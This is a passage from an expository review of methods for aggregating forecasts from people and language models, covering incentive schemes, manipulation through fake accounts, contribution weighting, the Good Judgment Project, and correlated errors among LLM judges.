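The result is hard to interpret because the experiment used two kinds of average. The researchers measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which was between 12% and 55% too low on the six questions. But students in the average condition saw the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses had pushed far too high. For assaults in Switzerland, the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 135,051, when the true number was 9,272. The inflated averages may explain why the group's error fell slightly in that condition, and they make the experiment a poor guide to the effect of showing a more sensible summary.

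Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, emphasised the effect on individuals. The crowd-error identity supports this reading, because the average individual error must fall if the spread falls and the crowd error stays the same. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". Both can be right, because seeing other estimates helps an adviser who wants a better personal score but does little for an aggregator who could already average them.

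*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* later reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and on whether a few people influence everyone else. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's reluctance to change their estimates to decide whom to rely on.

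### Rewarding those who are right when most are wrong

Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, used a model to study which rewards would keep advisers from all relying on the same information. In their model, many independent factors of different importance determine a yes-or-no outcome. Each adviser watches one factor and votes accordingly, the majority decides, and advisers gradually imitate those who earn more. With 10,000 factors, the results were:

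| Reward | What advisers end up watching | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for a correct vote | almost all watch the most important factor | barely above chance |
| Fixed sum shared among correct voters | the top 10% of factors | about 65% |
| Payment only if fewer than half are correct | all factors, in proportion to importance | close to 100% |

Spreading advisers evenly over the factors, without rewards, gave about 80%. The last scheme works because a factor that too few advisers watch often points to the right answer when the majority is wrong. Advisers who watch it therefore earn high rewards until enough others have switched to it.

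In the model, advisers always vote for what they see. A real adviser who is 80% sure of yes, and expects most others to vote yes, would expect to earn nothing by voting yes but to be paid 20% of the time by voting no. The scheme therefore encourages people to look for neglected information but also to misreport what they find. Mann and Helbing also keep the average reward constant in their simulation, whereas a real scheme with fixed prizes would rarely pay anyone once the majority was almost always right.

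Exponentiated gradient has a similar problem. It rewards advisers for moving the combined forecast in the right direction, and when the learning rate and the adviser's own weight are small, the expected reward changes linearly with the probability the adviser reports. An adviser who thinks an event is 70% likely and expects the combined forecast to be 60% therefore does best by reporting 100%.

### False identities

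If every new account gets the same starting weight, one person can gain influence by opening several. Someone who opens 100 accounts on a site with 100 honest forecasters starts with half the total weight, much like the clones under Hedge. They can also use the accounts to manufacture a good record. With 32 accounts, they can submit every possible set of answers to five yes-or-no questions, and one account will get all five right.

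Sempere and Lawsen point out that when a site scores forecasters relative to one another, someone can make their main account look better by using fake accounts to submit terrible forecasts on the same questions.

Hedge's regret bound grows slowly as accounts are added, so fake accounts can do only limited damage in the long run. But the bound helps little on a new site, where they may control the published forecast for months.

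A discount for overlapping errors removes the advantage of running several accounts that give the same forecast, but it can give their owner a reason to disguise the copies. Suppose one person runs 20 accounts that repeat a forecast with an error variance of 1, and the aggregator merges accounts whose errors have a correlation above 0.95 and treats the rest as independent. If the owner adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each account's forecast, the correlation falls to 0.91, so the aggregator no longer merges them. Against one honest adviser with an error variance of 1, the accounts' combined share of the weight rises from 50% to 95%.

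An aggregator that knew the full covariance matrix would not have this problem. The average of the 20 noisy accounts has an error variance of 1.005, so together they would get slightly less weight than one clean account. But with a short record, the aggregator has to estimate that matrix, and the owner can change the noise or open new accounts. If the aggregator checks who owns each account, it doesn't have to infer shared ownership from the errors.

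### Answering only when it pays

Advisers can also gain by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that if a site ranks people by their average Brier score, someone with a score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Even if they forecast the true probability, their expected score on such a question is above 0.16, which would worsen their average. The aggregator then loses skilled advice on the most uncertain questions.

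Freund, Schapire and colleagues' method for handling skipped questions gives advisers a better incentive because it compares each of them with the combined forecast. Advisers then have reason to answer even a hard question when they know something others don't, and to stay silent when they would make the forecast worse.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) uses this kind of selective answering to let many users share their experience of the same advisers, even though some users may have different tastes or post false reports. The algorithm learns which users each adviser should advise.

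1. When a user needs a decision, each adviser speaks to the extent that their past advice to that user beat the combined advice.
2. The aggregator combines the advice of those who speak, using their weights.
3. After the user reports the losses, the aggregator updates the weights of those who spoke and leaves the others unchanged.

An adviser who is good for the honest users can gain weight by advising only them, so false reports from other users do little harm. With N users, M advisers and T decisions in total, any group of honest users has regret of at most order √(T(log M + N)) against the best single adviser for that group. In a refined version of this bound, the regret per user depends on the logarithm of one over the honest share of users. Sharing reports can therefore help even when most users are dishonest, if there are enough honest users and many advisers.

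The refined version also makes advisers more cautious about speaking. If an adviser's weight rises by 10% after one decision and falls by 10% after the next, it ends at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its original value. Advisers therefore speak only when they expect to raise the logarithm of their weight.

Selective answering helps when the goal is to match the best adviser, but it can hurt when the goal is to find the best combination of advisers. An adviser like Faye, who is less accurate than the others but errs independently of them, would usually lose weight by answering. If she stays silent to avoid that, the aggregator can't use her answers to offset the others' errors.

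## Results with human forecasters

Rules that reward individual accuracy give too little weight to someone like Faye, whose errors differ from everyone else's. A rule can instead reward people for how much they improve the group's forecast. Researchers have tested this idea and simpler ways of using track records on real forecasts.

### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight people by their contribution to the crowd.

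1. For each past question, score the equal average of everyone's forecasts.
2. Remove one forecaster and score the average of the rest.
3. Subtract the second score from the first. The forecaster's contribution is the mean difference over all the questions that person answered.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution is negative, and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose Ana says 90%, Ben and Carl each say 60%, and the event happens. The equal average of 70% has a squared loss of 0.09. Without Ana, the average would be 60%, with a loss of 0.16, so she contributes 0.07. Without either Ben or Carl, it would be 75%, with a loss of 0.0625, so each of them contributes −0.0275.

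In a crowd of n people, let e be one forecaster's error and E the error of the average of all the others. If n is large, the forecaster's contribution is approximately

(2/n) × (mean of E² − mean of e × E)

The second mean is small if the forecaster's errors are small or only weakly related to everyone else's. The rule therefore rewards both accuracy and independence. Someone who always repeats the average of the others contributes zero, however accurate that average is.

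Faye ranks first under this rule, although she is the least accurate. Removing her raises the error variance of the equal average from 0.567 to 0.9, while removing Dana or Eli raises it only to 0.625, so her contribution is nearly six times as large as either of theirs. But weighting people in proportion to these contributions would give her 74% of the total weight, twice her optimal share, and result in an error variance of 0.88. In a small group, contributions are a better guide to whom to keep than to how much weight each person should get. In a crowd of hundreds, one person is much less likely to get such a large share.

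### Two tests of contribution weights

Budescu and Chen's first test used a public website where volunteers forecast yes-or-no events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields. By January 2012, 1,233 people had made forecasts across 104 events. Budescu and Chen weighted only the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, of whom about 220 had positive contributions. They set the weights for each event using the other 103 events. The table converts their scores to Brier scores.

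| Method | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.117 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 0.135 |
| Equal weights, at least ten answers | 420 | 0.163 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Weights from own past scores, top forecasters only | 220 | 0.199 |
| Weights from own past scores | 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the Brier score by 28% compared with equal weights for the 420 forecasters. Choosing which forecasters to include accounted for about 60% of this gain, and weighting them unequally accounted for the other 40%. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the gain was only 7%.

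Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than weighting them equally. Budescu and Chen argue that forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so individual scores do little to distinguish them. But the volunteers also chose which events to forecast, and could score well by choosing easy ones. Contributions adjust for this by comparing each person with others on the same event, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding independence and how much from adjusting for difficulty. A fairer comparison would have used weights based on each person's score relative to others on the same events.

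Weights based on the other 103 events relied on some outcomes that came later. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new events, recalculating the weights after each outcome. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90, and the mean Brier score fell 26%, from 0.164 to 0.121, although the paper gives the improvement as 39%. When they calculated separate weights for each subject, the method failed on the 16 economic events, where the Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.214. Only about ten positive contributors forecast each of those events.

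Their second study used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. Ninety people had made at least two forecasts, and about 47 took part each quarter. They assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation and economic growth, which the researchers reduced to seven. On a scale where 100 is perfect, someone who gave all seven ranges the same probability would score 57.15. The researchers predicted each year using weights based on earlier years.

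For inflation, equal weighting scored 57.86 and contribution weighting 60.97, a 7% reduction in loss. For growth, the scores were 53.39 and 54.48, both worse than giving every range the same probability. A weighting rule can do little to improve a forecast when hardly anyone in the group has useful knowledge.

The inflation forecasts also show that contribution and individual accuracy can diverge. Of the 76 people who made at least ten forecasts, 15 had a positive average contribution even though they scored worse than they would have by giving every range the same probability. Some started with poor contributions and improved, while others did the reverse, so an average over their whole record would be slow to reflect their current value.

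### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known use of track records was in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Teams forecast events such as whether a world leader would stay in office. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It trained forecasters, put some of them in teams, and combined their forecasts with a formula that differs from a plain average in several ways.

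In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) applied a version of the formula to 694,442 of the project's forecasts, from 9,480 people on 303 questions.

1. **Recency.** Keep the most recent 72% of the forecasts on the question and ignore the rest.
2. **Track record and updating.** Give each forecaster an accuracy score based on resolved questions and a frequency score based on how often they have updated their forecast on this one. Both scores run from 0.1 to 1, and the weight is their product.
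3. **Extremising.** Push the weighted average p away from 50%, by replacing it with p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5).

A forecaster with the lowest score on both measures gets 1% of the weight of one with the highest score on both. Extremising multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, so 70% becomes 78%, 90% becomes 96%, and 50% stays the same.

How far to extremise depends on how much information the forecasters share. Moving a forecast from 70% to 78% reduces expected squared error only if such events happen more than 74% of the time, the midpoint. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, analysts typically choose the amount of extremising that would have worked best on past forecasts. That amount may be too large if the forecasters later share more of their information.

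Weighting and extremising can have much the same effect, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helps. Suppose Ana says 90% and has a weight of 0.5 (an accuracy score of 1 times a frequency score of 0.5). Ben and Carl both say 60% and have weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The equal average is 70%. Weighting alone raises it to 79%, extremising alone raises it to 78%, and doing both raises it to 88%. If the event happens, comparing only 70% with 88% doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each step.

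In the main published experiment, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets, where they traded on 261 events, or to polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The polls had their largest advantage early in long-running questions. The combination of methods clearly mattered, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weighting by past performance.

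Martin's test is also inconclusive. It measured the chance that a case in which the event happened received a higher probability than a case in which it didn't. The formula scored 0.985, higher than any of the Bayesian networks or logistic regressions in the comparison. But extremising never changes the order of two forecasts, so this measure can't detect any benefit from it. Martin also didn't compare the formula with a plain average, so the test doesn't show what the weights and the recency rule added.

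The project also gave extra weight to "superforecasters", the top 2% of its participants. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that their combined forecasts outperformed those of the intelligence community by about 30%. That comparison is with outsiders, so it doesn't show how much they improved on the project's own crowd. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* adds that identifying superforecasters let the project help them improve as well as weight them more heavily, so their later results reflect more than selection. The experiment with markets and polls excluded superforecasters.

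Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has published two combined forecasts. One is a median that favours recent predictions, and the other weights people by past performance and also extremises. Comparing the two would not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of extremising.

### Does past accuracy last?

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of a track record. It uses archived data from the Good Judgment Project to predict each forecaster's accuracy in one season from their accuracy in the previous one. The correlation averaged 0.70 across three pairs of seasons, with 990 forecasters in total.

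This is strong evidence that some differences between forecasters last, but it probably overstates how well past accuracy predicts skill. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy, measured relative to others on the same questions, by the share of questions that person answered. Someone who answers many questions every year therefore tends to stay further from the average on this measure. The correlation between a person's past accuracy and the success of a single later forecast was only 0.13, partly because a single outcome depends so much on luck.

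Karvetski and colleagues then tested whether choosing forecasters by their track record improves the combined forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty from the people who had been most accurate the previous season, and compared the mean or median of those forecasts with that of all thirty. They weighted the forecasts they kept equally and didn't extremise. Past accuracy was among the best ways to choose forecasters, and selection improved the mean more than the median.

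The median of all thirty was generally more accurate than the mean, because wild forecasts affect it less. Selection therefore improves the mean partly by removing people who make wild forecasts, and an aggregator with no records of past accuracy can get some of the same benefit by taking the median.

### Small selected crowds

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) proposed a simpler way to use track records. The aggregator ranks people by their average past error, keeps the best few and averages their forecasts with equal weights. As Budescu and Chen describe the result, three to six well-chosen people can do as well as the whole crowd.

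An aggregator can rely on so few people because ignoring the rest loses little accuracy when errors overlap heavily, as the variance formula for an equally weighted average shows. Suppose 100 people each have an error variance of 1, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.505, while the average of five chosen at random has 0.6. Five selected people with the same correlation therefore do better than the crowd if their individual error variances are at least 16% lower. If the correlation were 0.1, their variances would have to be at least 61% lower.

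Budescu and Chen tried this on the inflation forecasts, choosing the group by contribution instead of average error. An equal average of the six best contributors scored 62.57, compared with 60.97 for contribution weights on everyone with a positive contribution and 57.86 for the whole crowd. With fewer than 16 people, equal weights beat contribution weights, which is consistent with research on the forecast combination puzzle. With fewer than three, both methods did worse than averaging everyone. Budescu and Chen found that six was the best number by trying many sizes on the same data, so 62.57 is probably somewhat too high. Groups of similar size also did well, which makes the general result more reliable than the exact number.

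Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, found the same advantage in fantasy football, where millions of people pick real players for imaginary teams and earn points when those players do well. Past results could identify in advance small groups whose combined picks beat those of the whole crowd.

For groups chosen at random, most of the benefit comes from the first few members. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, Reeves and Pennock studied 2,231 people who gave probabilities for American football games in 2004. The table shows how many of them did better over the season than the average group of each size.

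| Group | Individuals who did better |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 64% |
| 5 people | 16% |
| 10 people | 5% |
| Everyone | 6 people, or 0.3% |

The first figure is above half because some very poor scores pulled the average down. A plain average of probabilities beat the other ways of combining forecasts that Reeves and Pennock tried for random groups, but they found some evidence that averaging odds works better for a group of only the best forecasters.

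### How group size changes whom to choose

The error variance of an equal average of N people's forecasts is 1/N times the average individual error variance plus (N − 1)/N times the average covariance between pairs of people's errors. These weights are 20% and 80% for five people, and 1% and 99% for a hundred.

Suppose an aggregator can recruit either a group of economists or a mixed group of amateurs. Each economist's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two economists have a covariance of 0.5. For the amateurs, the variance is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.4. The table shows the error variance of each group's average forecast.

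| Group size | Economists | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The economists are the better choice for a group of fewer than six, and the amateurs for a larger one. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) proved a more general result for groups that mix types of forecaster. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance should dominate a large one.

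Accuracy still matters in a large group, because covariance depends on the size of the errors as well as their correlation. If everyone's errors shrink by the same proportion and the correlations stay the same, the group's error shrinks by that proportion, however large the group is. Large groups of amateurs are more accurate than large groups of economists because the correlation between the amateurs' errors is 0.27, compared with 0.5 for the economists, which more than offsets the amateurs' larger individual errors.

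Douven cites a study, written with three colleagues and due to appear in *Cognitive Science*, which also found that human groups were more accurate when their members' probability judgments were less correlated, even after allowing for the members' average accuracy. The finding supports recruiting people who judge differently if they are equally good, but it doesn't show how much individual accuracy an aggregator should give up for less correlated judgments.

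### How much a crowd gains

Some large data sets show much smaller gains from combining forecasts. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) extended Reia and Fontanari's work to 15,455 sets of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The sets covered 20 economic indicators and averaged 35 forecasters each.

| Forecast | Average error, as a share of the true value |
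|---|---|
| Best forecaster in each set, known afterwards | 15% |
| Median of the group | 19% |
| Mean of the group | 20% |
| Forecaster chosen at random | about 22% |
| Standard statistical model (ARIMA) | 31% |

Averaging the group's forecasts therefore reduced the error of a random forecaster by only about a tenth, from 22% to 20%. If the 35 forecasters had made independent, unbiased errors, averaging would have reduced it to about 4%. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari assume that the forecasts are independent because the economists don't see one another's answers, but economists who work separately can still rely on the same data and theories. The observed reduction corresponds roughly to an error correlation of 0.8, or an effective number of advisers of only 1.2, although shared bias could produce the same result.

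The errors also varied widely across sets. The group mean was within 5% of the truth in 58% of the sets and more than 10% off in 28%. In about 3% of the sets, the error was larger than the true value, and these sets account for at least 3 of the 20 percentage points of average error.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation probably owes much to people repeating stories about its successes and forgetting its failures. The mean beat every member of the group in only 1.5% of the sets, and the median did so in 2.6%. But this is a very demanding test, because with 35 economists, someone will usually be closer to the truth than the average, and it may be a different person each time. Over a whole season of football games, much of that luck evened out, and only six of 2,231 people did better than the crowd. An aggregator who has to choose a forecaster beforehand can't know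 who will win each set, so the 15% in the table is not an achievable target for any weighting method.

These results concern plain means and medians. Weights might do better, though they can't remove an error that every economist shares.

### Weights without a track record

When advisers' past accuracy isn't on record, an aggregator can weight them by other signs of skill. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) point out that measuring how well someone assigns probabilities to yes-or-no events takes far more test questions than Cooke's panels need for numerical quantities. They therefore based weights on other signs, including the quality of people's reasoning, their willingness to change their minds, their prior knowledge and how extreme or precise their estimates were.

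On three data sets, most of these methods had very similar accuracy, calibration and informativeness, though a couple were consistently among the best or the worst. Most beat the simple average and the median. In two of the data sets, the experts had discussed one another's estimates before giving their final ones, which may have left less for the weights to correct.

Karvetski and colleagues had more success with written explanations. They used a language model to check each explanation for sixty patterns, such as the use of past frequencies or an oversimplified view of the problem. The researchers then used the previous season's results to turn these patterns into a quality score. A forecaster's average quality score over a season correlated at 0.55 with accuracy in that season, compared with 0.70 for past accuracy. This average score was also one of the best ways to choose whose forecasts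 to combine.

Scoring each explanation separately was much less useful for this purpose, although the separate scores predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than past accuracy did. The scores were better for detecting poor forecasts than for finding the best ones, and a median already limits the damage from a few poor forecasts. Human readers tended to rate longer explanations more highly. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, which had almost no relation to the accuracy of the forecast.

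## Results with groups of language models

People on a forecasting site skip questions and drop out, so two forecasters may have answered few of the same questions. Language models can all answer the same thousands of questions, so researchers can measure the overlap of their errors much more precisely. The results describe only the models tested, and newer models may share more or fewer errors.

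### Nine judges with about two votes

Researchers often use language models as "judges" that grade text or choose between two answers, and combine several judges' answers by majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the judges decided for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

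The judges' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their own error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

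Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the people had chosen the same answer as the panel. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items from each of three other data sets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two replies.

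| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

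For comparison, Kohli drew ten of the hundred human labels for each item and found effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the first three data sets, so people's errors overlapped much less than the models' did. Random slips also lower the correlation between people's errors, which raises the effective number, so less overlap doesn't make people better judges.

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options, or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the overlap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Adding judges did not help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used 32 judges on the three human-labelled tasks and found effective numbers between 1.97 and 2.23.

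### Could better weights help?

The effective number applies to an equal average and doesn't limit what unequal weights can do, so it doesn't support Kohli's argument that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. For example, Gina's and Hugo's errors had a correlation of 0.8, and their combined forecast has an error variance of 2.05 with equal weights and 0.8 with the best weights.

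Kohli's own results also contradict the claim. Putting all the weight on one judge is a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it raises accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%. That closes 46% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel, compared with 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli points out that finding the best judge requires the true answers, but so does computing the accuracy weights in the same comparison. Because Kohli picked the best judge on the same items, luck may account for about a percentage point of its lead.

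The test of accuracy weights was also weak. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy instead of its log-odds of being right. On MNLI, the accuracies ran from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the best judge got only about 11% more weight than the worst. Log-odds weights would have differed more.

The weights based on error correlations gave the most accurate vote on three of the four data sets and the least accurate on the fourth, AlphaNLI. They did not account for how often each judge erred, so they were not the best weights for a known covariance matrix. Balasubramanian and colleagues had more success with six other models when they modelled the dependence between each pair. None of the weighted votes in Kohli's test was nearly as accurate as the simulated independent panel.

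### Learned weights on forecasting questions

Douven asked 15 models for the probability that statements from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, would turn out to be true. Douven ran five small models locally: Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The others were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-chat, Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of them could search the internet.

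Douven used 160 older questions to fit a small neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the forecasts into a probability. He then tested both on 94 questions that resolved after every language model's training data ended.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Formula with two models | 0.243 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
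| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The regression's score is 23% lower than the mean's, but only 0.009 lower than the score from forecasting 50% on every question (third row). That baseline also beats the neural network. If the regression's forecasts were typically 15 points away from 50%, luck alone would move its score by about 0.015, which is more than its lead over the baseline.

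Part of the gain may therefore come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%. On the test questions, the mean forecast was no better than chance at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. If the mean forecast contained no information, moving it halfway to 50% on every question would have lowered its score to about 0.266, almost the same as the neural network's, without weighting some models more than others.

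The two-model formula pulls forecasts towards 50%. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the result is always between 27% and 73%, and it is exactly 50% whenever the two models agree. About half of the 94 test questions were also in the data that Douven used to find the formula, so its score is not a fully independent test.

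The learned methods' probabilities did contain some information about which events would happen. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time and the neural network 66%, both more than two standard errors above chance. But the regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lower score came from large gains on a minority of them.

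Douven also found that the size of a model's weight, ignoring its sign, had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy rank. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. This fits the theory that a weaker adviser can help correct a stronger one. With only 15 models, however, a rank correlation as far from zero as 0.48 would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

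### When the record contains the answers

A language model can have a good track record because it remembers outcomes from its training data. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the actual outcome on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. The average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of the other ten across the original 208 questions, but only 9% higher on the 94 later questions.

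The rankings also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from second place to ninth and LLaMA 3.1 8B rising from fourteenth to sixth, although 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking. Douven's learned weights came from the older questions, so the weights may partly reflect which models had seen the outcomes. An aggregator that weights language models by past accuracy should use only questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

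### Grouping models by family

When records are short, an aggregator might treat models from the same family as near-clones. Bugaud (2026) tried this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Five were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the other twelve came from seven other families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Molmo, Phi-4, LLaVA, Pixtral and Idefics. On VQAv2, the largest of three data sets, the mean error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

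In the flat vote, each model's vote was weighted by the log-odds of its own accuracy. In the family vote, models voted within their families first, and each family then cast one vote with a log-odds weight. Bugaud also tried a softer correction, which divides a model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4 and multiplies it by the accuracy of the family's best member. The division cuts the weight of each of the five Qwen2.5-VL models by almost half.

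| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Flat vote | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Family vote | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Softer correction | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |

The family vote did worse than the flat vote on two of the three data sets. The softer correction beat the flat vote on all three, but by only 0.17 to 0.31 percentage points. Bugaud emphasises questions where the best model was right and the majority was wrong, on which the flat vote scored 0% and the family vote 18% to 26%. But almost any other rule looks better than the flat vote on questions chosen because the majority got them wrong. On VQAv2, the family vote gained slightly less on these questions than it lost on the easy ones.

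Bugaud expects family voting to help if errors overlap more within families than across them, every family is right more than half the time, and some families are much larger than others. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, Phi-4 was right only 46% of the time, so giving its family a separate vote made the results worse.

Kohli's results give less reason to group models by family. The three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.56. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Seven judges with the original panel's average correlation would have had an effective number of 2.09, so the remaining judges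 overlapped more than the original panel did.

The word "family" means different things in the two studies. Three of Bugaud's Qwen2.5-VL models were the same 7-billion-parameter model with different additional training, while Kohli's panel never had more than two models from one developer. Grouping by family is most likely to help when one family contributes several near-copies and the other families are about as accurate. It can do little to correct errors that all the models share, such as those that contribute to the 0.53 correlation across Bugaud's families.

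Other studies also suggest that whether two models share a developer is an unreliable guide to how much their errors overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Such comparisons can mislead, though. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that ordinary error correlations are low for pairs with very different accuracies. If one model errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions and another on 40%, their correlation can't exceed 0.41, even if the second makes every error the first does. A family with both small and large models may therefore look more diverse than it is.

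Even a real drop in error correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

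If the two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is their error correlation, the chance that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation r between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance, the share of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. If r is 0.26 but the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims, joint acceptance is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering both models' acceptance rates to 15% reduces joint acceptance to 6.8%.

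### Overlap in good and bad cases

A single correlation may not show whether models wrongly reject the same good cases or wrongly accept the same bad ones. Li and Hai (2026) measured these two kinds of shared error separately in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

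Twenty of the models were open-weight, had 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and came from families such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma and Yi. The other eight were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2, Grok-4.5, Nova Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Li and Hai assume that each language model forms a hidden score and approves a case if the score passes a cut-off. They estimate the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the resulting errors. For two language models that are each wrong 20% of the time, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, similar to Kohli's average. In Li and Hai's simplest statistical model, the majority of an unlimited number of such language models would still be wrong 14% of the time.

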